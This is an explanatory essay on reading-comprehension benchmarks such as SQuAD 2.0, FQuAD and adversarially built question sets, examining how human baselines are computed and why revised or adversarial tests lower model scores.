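A majority vote removes many individual slips. If each of five workers correctly judged whether a question was answerable 85% of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time. Real workers' errors overlap, since the same plausible wrong answer can mislead several of them, so the true benefit is smaller. The dataset's makers broke ties by preferring an answer to an abstention and a shorter answer to a longer one. The resulting human score reflects the pooled answers of a small group, whereas the SQuAD 1.1 figure reflects one person working quickly.

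The older procedure put people at another disadvantage. It used one of the collected answers as the human response, which left that response with one fewer reference to match than a machine's answer to the same question, and an extra reference can raise a score but never lower it.

Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that the single-person method probably underestimated human accuracy. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) and add that low pay may have reduced the workers' performance.

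Human scores are easier to compare across benchmark versions when they are calculated the same way. *FQuAD* (2020), which introduces a French counterpart of SQuAD, treats each of three answers in turn as the human response, scores it against the other two, and averages the three results. From the first version's test set to the next, human F1 fell from 92.1 to 91.2 and exact match fell from 78.4 to 75.9. Because the method stayed the same, the researchers could reasonably conclude that the new questions were somewhat harder for people.

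### Why SQuAD has several human scores

The two human F1 scores for the original SQuAD are for different releases. The 86.8 in the 2016 paper is for version 1.0, which Rajpurkar and colleagues used for all their experiments in that paper, and the 91.2 on the leaderboard is for version 1.1. Course slides from the University of Illinois also label 91.2 as a version 1.1 test result.

Neither the leaderboard nor the 2018 paper explains why the human score rose by 4.4 points between releases. In version 1.0, people scored 90.5 on the development set and 86.8 on the test set, while the logistic regression model scored 51.0 on both. If the test questions had been harder, the model would probably have done worse on them too. The workers' answers to the test questions may instead have been less consistent, and version 1.1 may have corrected or added to them. *NewsQA* cites the development-set figure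 of 90.5 as the human score for SQuAD.

The size of the original gap depends on which human score one uses. DocQA + ELMo's 85.8 is 1.0 point below the human score of 86.8, although that comparison mixes versions 1.0 and 1.1. It is 5.4 points below the leaderboard's 91.2, and 9.3 below the 95.1 that Miller and colleagues themselves scored after practising on 500 questions. If the original gap were measured against their score, it would have grown by 13.9 points on SQuAD 2.0 rather than 17.8, but this would compare a few practised researchers with a majority vote of crowdworkers.

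Human F1 fell by 1.7 points on SQuAD 2.0, but exact match rose by 4.5. Exact match penalises people for marking a few words too many or too few, which can't happen when the correct response is to abstain. A majority vote also tends to select the most common way of marking an answer.

This rise in human exact match affects claims that machines have overtaken people, because it shrinks the machines' lead. Declerck and colleagues report that the best systems led people by 8.3 points of exact match on SQuAD 1.1 and by 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0. The best exact-match score on the leaderboard did not fall between the two tests; it is 90.6 on SQuAD 1.1, from a single model, and 90.9 on SQuAD 2.0, from an ensemble.

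## Which questions make a revised test harder, and harder for whom?

Some unanswerable questions are much easier to recognise than others. In a control experiment by Rajpurkar and colleagues, DocQA + ELMo scored far higher when computer-generated unanswerable questions replaced the human-written ones.

### Human-written and generated questions

One method of generating unanswerable questions uses a program to pair a paragraph with a question that a crowdworker wrote about a different part of the same article. The program chooses pairs that share words, but they are often easy to spot because the paragraph has little to do with the question. The other method uses a program to edit answerable questions, replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their antonyms, so that the paragraph no longer supplies the answer.

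| Design | F1 with borrowed questions | F1 with rule-edited questions | F1 with human-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

Every column had the same scoring rule, option to abstain and roughly equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the drop on SQuAD 2.0 depended on how people wrote the unanswerable questions, not only on their being unanswerable.

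If DocQA + ELMo scored 85.8 on the answerable questions each time, as it had on SQuAD 1.1, then by a rough calculation it abstained on about 93% of the rule-edited questions, 80% of the borrowed ones and 49% of the human-written ones. The true percentages are higher if it also abstained on some answerable questions. Rule-edited questions may be easy partly because a system can learn their fixed pattern from thousands of training examples.

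Rajpurkar and colleagues also read 100 of the human-written questions and sorted them by what made them unanswerable.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name, number or date | 21% | The passage gives a sea-level projection from a third assessment report, and the question asks about the fourth. |
| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread, and the question asks whose extinction made them decline. |
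| Mutual exclusion | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave away unconditionally. |
| Negation | 9% | Hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations, and the question asks what they have never outsourced. |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Troops left a city, fought a battle and returned, and the question asks after which battle they left for good. |
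| Other missing information | 24% | The passage names the bacterium behind the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered it. |
| Answerable after all | 7% | The worker made a mistake. |

The editing program produces only swaps and antonyms, which make up 41% of the questions in this sample. Another 52% are unanswerable for other reasons. This greater variety may explain part of the difficulty, but the researchers did not report scores by type, so it is unclear which types caused the most errors.

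The plausible wrong answers in the paragraphs probably contributed too, because they account for about half of the wrong answers that systems and people gave to unanswerable questions. The systems never saw which spans the workers had highlighted, so they chose the same ones independently. Some matches are unsurprising, since a paragraph may contain only one or two spans of the right type.

Unanswerable questions were hard for the systems of 2018 but are much easier for recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly declined to answer more than 90% of those it received.

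### Adding a distracting sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, published a year before SQuAD 2.0, Jia and Liang (2017) made SQuAD harder by adding one sentence to the end of each passage, leaving the questions and answers unchanged. In one example, the passage says that John Elway was 38 when he led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. The added sentence says that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". With that sentence added, a BiDAF ensemble changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

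Their main procedure, AddSent, creates the sentence in four steps:

1. A program alters the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It joins the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
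4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.

This leaves up to five sentences for each question. AddSent tries them all on the system being tested and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks one at random without running the system.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set. They also gave the questions to crowdworkers and took a majority vote of three.

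| Test-taker | F1 on original passages | F1 with a random added sentence | F1 with the worst added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet ensemble, the best on original passages | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

Adding one random sentence to a passage compares people and models more fairly than trying five sentences and counting the worst result. With five chances to make a mistake, people would sometimes slip even if all five passages were identical, and taking the worst result counts that slip against them. Choosing the worst sentence rather than a random one lowered the scores of both people and models by about 10 points. The random sentence alone lowered the models' scores by 29 points and people's by only 3.

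The models' errors suggest that they were matching words. In the four models studied more closely, when the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time. For people the figure was 27.3%, so most of their errors were ordinary mistakes. The BiDAF ensemble also did better when the question repeated wording from the original passage. The question and passage shared a run of four words in 41.5% of the cases where the ensemble stayed correct, and in 21.0% of the cases where it failed.

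Retraining almost removed the drop, but only for one form of the test. After BiDAF trained on passages with added sentences, its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a later training method that made models more robust to different types of added sentence without lowering the ordinary SQuAD score. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 remained more difficult after training, since DocQA + ELMo scored 66.3 even after training on 43,498 of them.

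Stronger models lost less to the added sentences. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collected results for two later systems.

| Model | Year | F1 on SQuAD | F1 with a random added sentence | F1 with the worst added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

The drop for the worst added sentence shrank from 42 points to 20 in two years. Bowman uses these figures to criticise papers that cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. But part of the improvement came from better reading in general rather than greater resistance to distractors. ReasoNet missed 3.2 times as many points with the worst sentence as without it, and XLNet still missed 2.8 times as many. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) likewise says that its best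 model, a version of BERT, led on both kinds of added sentence largely because it was better on ordinary SQuAD questions.

### Questions that beat a chosen model

Another way to make a test harder is to put a model in the loop. Workers write questions while a chosen model tries to answer them, and only the questions that it gets wrong enter the dataset. Researchers call the chosen model the adversary and the resulting test adversarial. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, built three such datasets from SQuAD passages:

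1. A worker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer.
2. The model answers the same question.
3. A program computes the token F1 between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the worker has to try again. Answering "New York City" instead of "New York" therefore counts as a win for the model.
4. If the overlap is lower, the worker wins and the question goes forward.
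5. For the development and test sets, three other people try to answer the question. The researchers discard it unless at least one of them gives a matching answer.

They ran the procedure separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa (a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT). All three had been trained on SQuAD 1.1. Each run produced 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions.

| Model in the loop | Its F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | Attempts that beat it | Questions that others could answer | Human F1 on the new test set |
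|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 |

The questions became harder for people as well as for machines. Human F1 fell by 4.8 points from the BiDAF set to the RoBERTa set, even though the researchers had removed the questions that none of the three checkers could answer. Human exact match rose from 62.6 to 63.9, then fell to 58.7.

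These human scores are not comparable with the 91.2 on the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard, because Bartolo and colleagues scored one randomly chosen person against a single reference answer, while SQuAD accepts several. The stricter rule also lowers machine scores. RoBERTa's score on half of the SQuAD development set fell from 93.6 to 86.3 when each question had only one reference answer.

The researchers then trained new copies of all three designs, some on SQuAD alone and others on SQuAD plus the 30,000 new training questions, and tested them on all three sets.

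| Model and training | F1 on SQuAD | F1 on the BiDAF set | F1 on the BERT set | F1 on the RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, SQuAD only | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BiDAF, with new questions | 70.4 | 27.0 | 29.2 | 27.4 |
| BERT, SQuAD only | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| BERT, with new questions | 87.2 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD only | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| RoBERTa, with new questions | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

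Stronger adversaries generally produced sets that were harder for every model design. BERT's SQuAD-only score fell from 60.5 on the BiDAF set to 28.9 on the RoBERTa set, so the RoBERTa set's difficulty did not come only from weaknesses specific to RoBERTa. But the choice of adversary also affected the models' ranking. RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on the BiDAF and BERT sets but lower on the RoBERTa set, both before and after the extra training.

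Extra training raised BERT's score on the RoBERTa set by 25 points without lowering its SQuAD score. BiDAF gained much less, scoring at most 29.2 on any of the new sets. The hard questions therefore follow patterns that BERT and RoBERTa could learn from examples but BiDAF mostly could not. RoBERTa's 74.1 on the BiDAF set is already close to the human score of 78.5. Bartolo and colleagues warn that a set built against a weak model can become outdated as models improve.

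To see what made the questions hard, the team labelled 100 from each set by hand. For 57% of the SQuAD questions, the passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question, compared with 8% in the BiDAF set. The new questions relied more on paraphrase, outside knowledge and combining several facts. The longest run of words they shared with the passage averaged about two words instead of three. Fewer had a date, name or number as the answer, the types that models did best on.

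### How selection lowers scores

A model in the loop lowers scores even if the workers' questions are no harder than usual. Suppose workers write 1,000 ordinary questions and model A answers 800 correctly. If the benchmark's makers keep only the 200 that A got wrong, A's score falls from 80% to 0%, though neither A nor the questions have changed.

The effect on another model depends on how many of A's failures it shares. In the table below, B, C and D score the same on the full set, and E scores higher.

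| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Failures shared with A | Score on the 200 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 200 | 0 |
| B, errors unrelated to A's | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| C, errors partly the same | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| D, errors identical | 80 | 200 | 0 |
| E, better, but with similar errors | 90 | 80 | 60 |

The score on the kept questions, as a fraction, is

1 − (share of questions that both models fail) / (share that A fails)

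For C this is 1 − 0.12/0.20, or 0.40. Rankings can also reverse. E beats B by 10 points on the full set but trails it by 20 on the kept questions, because A also misses most of the few questions E misses.

Selecting the questions that a model fails also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. If 30 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer and model A answers them correctly, all 30 count as failures and enter the new set. The share of questions with a wrong reference answer then rises from 3% to 15% (30 of 200), and careful people lose points as well as models. Having other workers check each question, as Bartolo and colleagues did, removes many of the faulty ones.

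Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, measured the effect of selection by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model in the loop. They gave all the groups the same passages and paid a bonus for each question the model got wrong. The models were trained on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people had typed into a search engine. The table gives exact-match scores for the experiment with BERT in the loop.

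| Questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, similar to the training data | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| New questions, no model in the loop | 32.5 | 32.7 |
| New questions, random sample of attempts to beat BERT | 29.6 | 28.6 |
| New questions, only the attempts that beat BERT | 0.0 | 7.3 |

Most of BERT's fall from 73.3 to 0 came from replacing search queries with questions that crowdworkers wrote without an adversary, which lowered each model's score by 40.8 points. When crowdworkers tried to beat BERT, the scores fell by only another 3 or 4 points. Keeping only the successful attempts removed BERT's remaining 29.6 points, because BERT had answered all of those questions wrongly, and lowered RoBERTa's score from 28.6 to 7.3. If RoBERTa's errors had been unrelated to BERT's, its score would have stayed near 28.6. These figures cover only passages for which at least one attempt succeeded,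 and those passages may be harder than average.

AddSent also selects the sentence that hurts the tested system most. To measure how far this effect carries over to other systems, Jia and Liang selected sentences against Match-LSTM, another neural network of the time, and tested BiDAF on them. BiDAF scored 45.7 with random sentences, 40.3 with the sentences Match-LSTM handled worst, and 34.3 with the sentences BiDAF itself handled worst. About half of the selection effect carried over.

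A second procedure, AddAny, searches for any ten words that mislead a given system, and usually produces gibberish. Strings found by targeting BiDAF reduced its score from 75.5 to 4.8. Strings found by targeting Match-LSTM reduced BiDAF's score only to 57.1, so most of the effect was specific to the targeted system.

The workers who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions tried to make them deceptive, but they wrote without feedback from a model, and nobody discarded the questions that DocQA + ELMo answered correctly. Selection against DocQA + ELMo therefore can't explain that system's 19.5-point drop.

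### The dispute over adversarial tests

Bowman argues that absolute scores on adversarial tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Any model that makes errors will score zero on a test made up of the questions it gets wrong, and very similar models will also do badly. One could also assemble a test on which a competent person scores 0%, because careful readers sometimes disagree with the majority about an answer. This criticism applies to claims such as "models score only 20%, so they can't read", but not necessarily to using adversarial tests to compare models.

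Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a new model can lead an adversarial leaderboard by making fewer errors than the adversary (the model used to select the questions) or just by making different ones, since the test contains only questions that the adversary got wrong. Researchers could gain points by training a model on text that the adversary never saw, so that its mistakes differ. The selection also removes questions that test skills the adversary has already mastered, even if those skills are essential to reading.

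Kaushik and colleagues' data show this narrowing. Of 1,130 development questions written by workers without a model, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Of the same number of adversarial questions, which had beaten BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who". A model that was very bad with dates would lose few points on a test made of these adversarial questions. Training on them usually improved results on other adversarial tests, but it did not make models better at reading comprehension in general. On 9 of 12 outside datasets, BERT did significantly worse after training on the adversarial questions than after training on the same number of ordinary new ones.

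Bartolo and colleagues found more variety. Their adversarial questions also had fewer dates than SQuAD's, but they used a wider mix of question words and required more kinds of inference. The two findings are compatible because a test can lose easy question types while gaining difficult ones. An adversarial set may therefore be a useful supplement to an ordinary test but a poor replacement for it.

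The largest study of unfair rankings is by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They automatically filtered four existing tests, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. Two of the tests were multiple-choice, and two were about whether one sentence follows from another. The filter trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the questions, removes the questions that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest.

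Stronger adversaries generally left harder questions for all the models. On MNLI, one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking of the models also varied with the adversary. A model that came from the same pretrained network as the adversary nearly always fell several places, and never rose.

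Phang and colleagues acknowledge that chance could explain part of the instability in the rankings. If all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky guesses can change their order. Chance doesn't explain why models related to the adversary are consistently penalized. The filter also tended to keep questions on which the original annotators had disagreed, especially with stronger adversaries. Some of these questions may be truly difficult, while others are ambiguous or mislabeled.

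The same researchers ran a smaller comparison on the three sets from *Beat the AI*. Every model scored lower on them than on SQuAD, and the better models still tended to score higher. There were signs that a model's score dropped further on questions written to fool that model. But the researchers tested only two of the models that question writers had tried to fool, so they drew no firm conclusion about questions written this way.

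A later experiment supports the view that questions written to fool a model are harder for everyone, but far harder for that model. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers write multiple-choice questions either freely or with the aim of fooling a model called UnifiedQA. Workers who failed three times to fool UnifiedQA could submit a question anyway, so the model's score did not fall to zero.

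| Test-taker | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy on adversarial questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, the adversary | 72.4 | 27.1 | 45.3 |
| Average of eight other models | 81.6 | 67.4 | 14.2 |
| People | 89.0 | 85.7 | 3.3 |

Reporting only the adversary's drop would overstate the added difficulty for other models by a factor of three. Yet the other models lost 14.2 points and people lost 3.3, so the questions did reveal a weakness the models shared. Phang and colleagues therefore recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure a test's difficulty. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several adversaries together, which would make the test depend less on one model's quirks.

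Defenders of adversarial tests also point to the defects of ordinary ones. According to the documentation of DynaBench, a platform for collecting adversarial questions, ordinary benchmarks saturate, contain accidental cues, and have systems tuned to them by researchers. Bowman and Dahl accept these complaints but favour a different remedy: larger ordinary tests with more careful checking and better coverage. They estimate that such a test, with 500,000 examples and ten annotations each, would cost over $1 million even for a fairly simple task.

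Bowman and Dahl would still allow adversarial competitions, which compare how hard it is to write valid questions that beat each of several systems. The success rates in *Beat the AI* are close to this measure, and they avoid the selection effect because they also count failed attempts. From BiDAF to RoBERTa, errors on SQuAD fell by about 70%, from 22.5 points to 6.4, while the workers' success rate fell by only about a quarter, from 59.4% to 44.0%. RoBERTa was better by both measures, but its advantage was much smaller when people were looking for its weaknesses. The success rates include some invalid questions, since answerability was checked afterwards.

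Benchmark makers can also make a test harder without an adversary. Ivanov and Volkov (2025) found in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* that adding irrelevant answer options to a biology test lowered all models' scores by similar proportions, while asking questions in pairs lowered smaller models' scores more.

### Harder passages

A revision might replace simple texts with difficult ones to try to get harder questions. Sugawara and colleagues tested this with passages from seven sources, from children's stories to graduate-school entrance exams. They collected 620 questions per source, half of them adversarial. They defined a question's difficulty as the gap between human accuracy and the average accuracy of eight models.

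The table covers the questions for which two checkers both chose the writer's answer.

| Source of the passages | Human accuracy | Average model accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories (MCTest) | 95.8 | 74.7 | 21.1 |
| School English exams (RACE) | 94.9 | 76.1 | 18.8 |
| Wikipedia, science | 94.4 | 78.6 | 15.8 |
| Graduate entrance exams (ReClor) | 93.2 | 78.5 | 14.8 |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 90.3 | 78.4 | 11.9 |
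| Wikipedia, arts | 91.5 | 80.2 | 11.2 |
| Magazine articles (Slate) | 91.8 | 80.8 | 11.0 |

The gap between people and models was largest on the simplest passages. People did best on questions about children's stories, where the models did worst. Across all valid questions, the gap had almost no correlation with passage length (0.01) or word frequency (0.02). It had a weak negative correlation with a standard measure of reading level (−0.08), possibly because people also make more mistakes on complex texts. These results come from questions that crowdworkers wrote for the study, and an exam board might make better use of a difficult passage.

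The kind of reasoning a question required mattered more than the passage it was based on. Questions with a large gap between people and models were more likely to involve numbers, space and time, or logic. The source of the passage affected which kinds of questions the workers wrote, and technical passages led to more questions about logic. When Sugawara and colleagues measured difficulty by human accuracy alone, no kind of reasoning was significantly harder than the others.

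## Do other revised reading datasets show the same drop?

Adding unanswerable questions to SQuAD lowered DocQA + ELMo's score by 19.5 F1 points. Other researchers have since revised reading datasets in English and French and tested either the same model or a retrained model of the same design on both versions. The drops range from about 1 to about 26 points.

### Two revisions in French

FQuAD, the French counterpart of SQuAD, has had two revisions that changed different things. For version 1.1, the makers identified the types of questions that models trained on version 1.0 answered worst, which were "why" and "how" questions and those whose answers were verbs or adjectives. They asked the annotators to write more of these and changed nothing else in the procedure. *FQuAD* reports that CamemBERT-large, a French model similar to BERT with 340 million parameters, scored 93.3 F1 on the old test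 set and 92.2 on the new one. Human F1 fell by 0.9 points.

These averages understate the change because 2,189 of the 5,594 questions in the new test set come from the old one. People scored 92.1 on the old questions and 90.5 on the 3,405 added ones. The model's two averages imply that it scored about 91.5 on the added questions. Both therefore scored between 1 and 2 points lower on the added questions, and the model remained slightly ahead of people.

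The next revision had a much larger effect. *FQuAD2.0* (Heinrich, Viaud and Belblidia, 2022) kept every article, paragraph and answerable question and added 17,765 unanswerable questions. Annotators wrote these by altering answerable questions, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation. Unanswerable questions make up 42% of the development set. The researchers then retrained two sizes of CamemBERT.

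| Development-set result | CamemBERT-base | CamemBERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on version 1.1 | 88.1 | 91.8 |
| F1 on version 2.0 | 68.7 | 83.0 |
| Drop | 19.4 | 8.8 |
| F1 on the answerable questions in 2.0 | 82.5 | 90.1 |
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 49.9% | 73.4% |

The smaller model lost almost exactly as much as DocQA + ELMo did on SQuAD, and the larger one lost about as much as BERT. Both versions have the same answerable questions, so the loss can also be split by question type. Of the 19.4 points the smaller model lost, 3.2 came from lower scores on answerable questions, mainly because it wrongly declined to answer, and 16.2 came from its low success rate on unanswerable questions. For the larger model, the losses were 1.0 and 7.8 points.

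On SQuAD 2.0, by contrast, false abstentions accounted for most of the points that Hu and colleagues' reader lost. CamemBERT may have abstained too rarely because only 19% of its training questions were unanswerable, less than half the share in the development set.

The revision also widened the gap between the two models, from 3.7 points to 14.3, whereas the revision of SQuAD had almost eliminated DocQA's lead over BiDAF. Most of CamemBERT-large's advantage came from recognising unanswerable questions, but the size of that advantage varied by type of question. In a sample of 102 unanswerable questions, it abstained on 86% of those with a swapped name, number or date, compared with 36% for the smaller model. On questions where a slight imprecision in the wording made the plausible answer wrong, the figures were 56% and 50%, although the sample included only about 18 of these.

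Heinrich and colleagues did not measure human performance on version 2.0, which would have required collecting more answers to each unanswerable question. They compared its difficulty with SQuAD 2.0's by training an English and a French model of similar size, each on 50,000 answerable and 10,000 unanswerable questions. The English model scored 73.3 F1 on its dataset and the French one 66.1. They conclude that the French dataset is harder, but the two models had also been trained on different collections of ordinary text, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the models.

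### A Vietnamese revision without paired scores

*VLSP 2021* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar revision of the Vietnamese dataset UIT-ViQuAD. For version 2.0, annotators rewrote a random half of the old answerable questions so that the passage no longer answered them. For example, "In what year did Richard depart for Aquitaine with his mother?" became a question about when he departed *from* Aquitaine. The old answer serves as the plausible wrong answer. Five annotators also wrote new answerable questions that required more reasoning, spending at least three minutes on each.

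In a 2021 competition, the organisers' baseline scored 60.3 F1 on the private test set of version 2.0, and the best entry scored 77.2. These scores cover only the new version, so they don't measure a drop. A comparison of the same models on both versions would still have to separate the effect of the unanswerable questions from that of the harder answerable ones.

The competition does show how much scores can differ between two test sets of the same version. The best score on the public test set was 84.2, which was 7.0 points higher than the best on the private set. The baseline scored only 2.7 points higher on the public set. Teams made 551 submissions to the public set and 39 to the private set, so repeated attempts may have raised the best public score. *VLSP 2021* presents the dataset as challenging, but *Revealing Weaknesses of Vietnamese Language Models Through Unanswerable Questions*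 (2023) judged the dataset's unanswerable questions not challenging enough.

### Scoring questions in pairs

MuSiQue is an English dataset of multihop questions, which require a reader to combine several facts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built each one from two to four simpler questions. To answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", a system must identify Sam Nujoma as the first president and then find his successor. It receives 20 paragraphs, most of them irrelevant.

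MuSiQue has two versions. MuSiQue-Ans contains 24,814 answerable questions. MuSiQue-Full contains each of these twice, once with its usual paragraphs and once with paragraphs that lack the answer to one of the simpler questions it is built from. The wording is identical both times, so a model can tell whether the question is answerable only from the paragraphs.

Trivedi and colleagues trained the same designs separately for each version.

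| Design | F1 on MuSiQue-Ans | Score on MuSiQue-Full | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all the paragraphs together | 40.7 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Selects paragraphs, then answers | 52.3 | 34.8 | 17.5 |
| Answers step by step | 46.4 | 32.2 | 14.2 |
| Answers step by step, selecting paragraphs | 49.0 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
| Reads only one paragraph | 35.7 | 2.3 | 33.4 |

The drops resemble those on SQuAD, but MuSiQue-Full has a stricter scoring rule. A system earns points for a pair only if it correctly judges whether each version of the question is answerable. Its score for the pair is then the F1 of its answer to the answerable version. A system that always abstains scores zero, but would score 50 if each question counted separately, as in SQuAD 2.0.

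This rule explains both why the score fell and by how much. Suppose the best design answered as well as before whenever it correctly judged whether each question in a pair was answerable. Its score of 34.8 would then imply that it judged about two thirds of the pairs correctly (34.8 / 52.3). If its errors on the two questions were independent, it would have judged about 82% of individual questions correctly. Under SQuAD's rule, it would then have scored about 43 on the answerable questions and 82 on the unanswerable ones, for an average of 62. Its score would have risen by 10 points instead of falling by 17.5.

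Human scores would probably fall under the paired rule too. On a sample from MuSiQue-Ans, a majority vote of three workers scored 78.0 F1. For MuSiQue-Full, one of the researchers judged whether each of 50 questions was answerable, without answering them, and agreed with the dataset's labels on 45. If people judged 90% of questions correctly, with independent errors, they would get both right in 81% of pairs, and their score would fall from 78 to about 63. That drop is similar to the one for the four multihop designs, but the estimate is rough because it relies on one reader and 50 questions.

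The result for the last design in the table is harder to attribute to the rule. A system that reads only one paragraph cannot combine facts from several, yet it scored 35.7 on MuSiQue-Ans, more than two thirds of the best score. On MuSiQue-Full it scored close to zero, because one paragraph is usually not enough to tell whether a fact is missing from the others.

### Small edits that change the answer

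A revision can also make a test harder without adding unanswerable questions. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits to existing test questions that usually changed the correct answer. The edited versions of one question form a contrast set. For example, replacing "shortest" with "longest" changes the answer but almost none of the wording, so a system that relies on familiar wording will tend to repeat its old answer.

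Researchers who knew each dataset well, often its creators, wrote the edits, usually spending one to three minutes on each. They did not select edits that a model got wrong, so selection did not lower the scores as it does in adversarial tests. They tested one strong model per dataset, trained only on the original training set. Five of the ten datasets test reading or closely related skills.

| Dataset and skill | Original score | Score on edited questions | Drop | Consistency |
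|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, counting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |
| Quoref, working out who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 |
| ROPES, applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |

DROP and Quoref use F1, BoolQ uses accuracy, and the other two use exact match. Consistency is the percentage of sets in which the model answers the original question and every edited version correctly.

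One error fails a whole set, so consistency cannot exceed the share of originals the model gets right, or the share of edit groups it gets completely right. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions in 100 pairs correctly, making 40 errors. Its consistency is 80% if the errors fall in 20 pairs, 60% if they fall in 40 different pairs, and about 64% if they are scattered at random. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) therefore proposes judging a model's consistency against the range that its accuracy allows.

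Larger sets lower consistency further. BoolQ has an average of 4.8 edited questions per original, so a model with independent errors would pass only about one set in six. The model actually passed 59.0%, so its errors were concentrated in certain sets. In ROPES, each original has one edited version. Independent errors would give a consistency of 15.5%, close to the actual 17.6%, so the model was only slightly more likely to get the edited question right when it got the original right. This suggests that many of its correct answers did not depend on the detail that the edit changed.

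The edits to DROP also added difficulty. Some added a reasoning step to the question, while others changed the order of events, because crowdworkers had usually asked about events in the order they appeared in the paragraph. The model scored 67.5 F1 on questions with added steps but 47.3 on those with reordered events, so breaking a familiar pattern lowered its score more than adding reasoning did.

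Gardner and colleagues checked whether the edited questions were harder by answering at least 100 originals and their edited versions themselves, leaving out anyone who had written the edits. Human scores fell from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES and from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref. The researchers call human scores on the two versions comparable, which is reasonable for ROPES. But on Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder or unclear questions could explain nearly half of the model's drop. The researchers did not report human scores for DROP, BoolQ or MC-TACO.

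### Long documents: different tests under one name

LongBench, a test of how well language models handle long texts, changed so much in its second version that a difference between the two scores has no clear meaning. According to *MiniLongBench* (2025), the original has 4,750 items in English and Chinese, and its English texts average 6,711 words. Its 21 tasks include summarising documents and completing code as well as answering questions. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) introduced 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words.

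Each question in the new version has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with close to zero when answers must be written. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, about 4 points above the human baseline. On a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, o1-preview scored 44% and the human baseline was about 38%.

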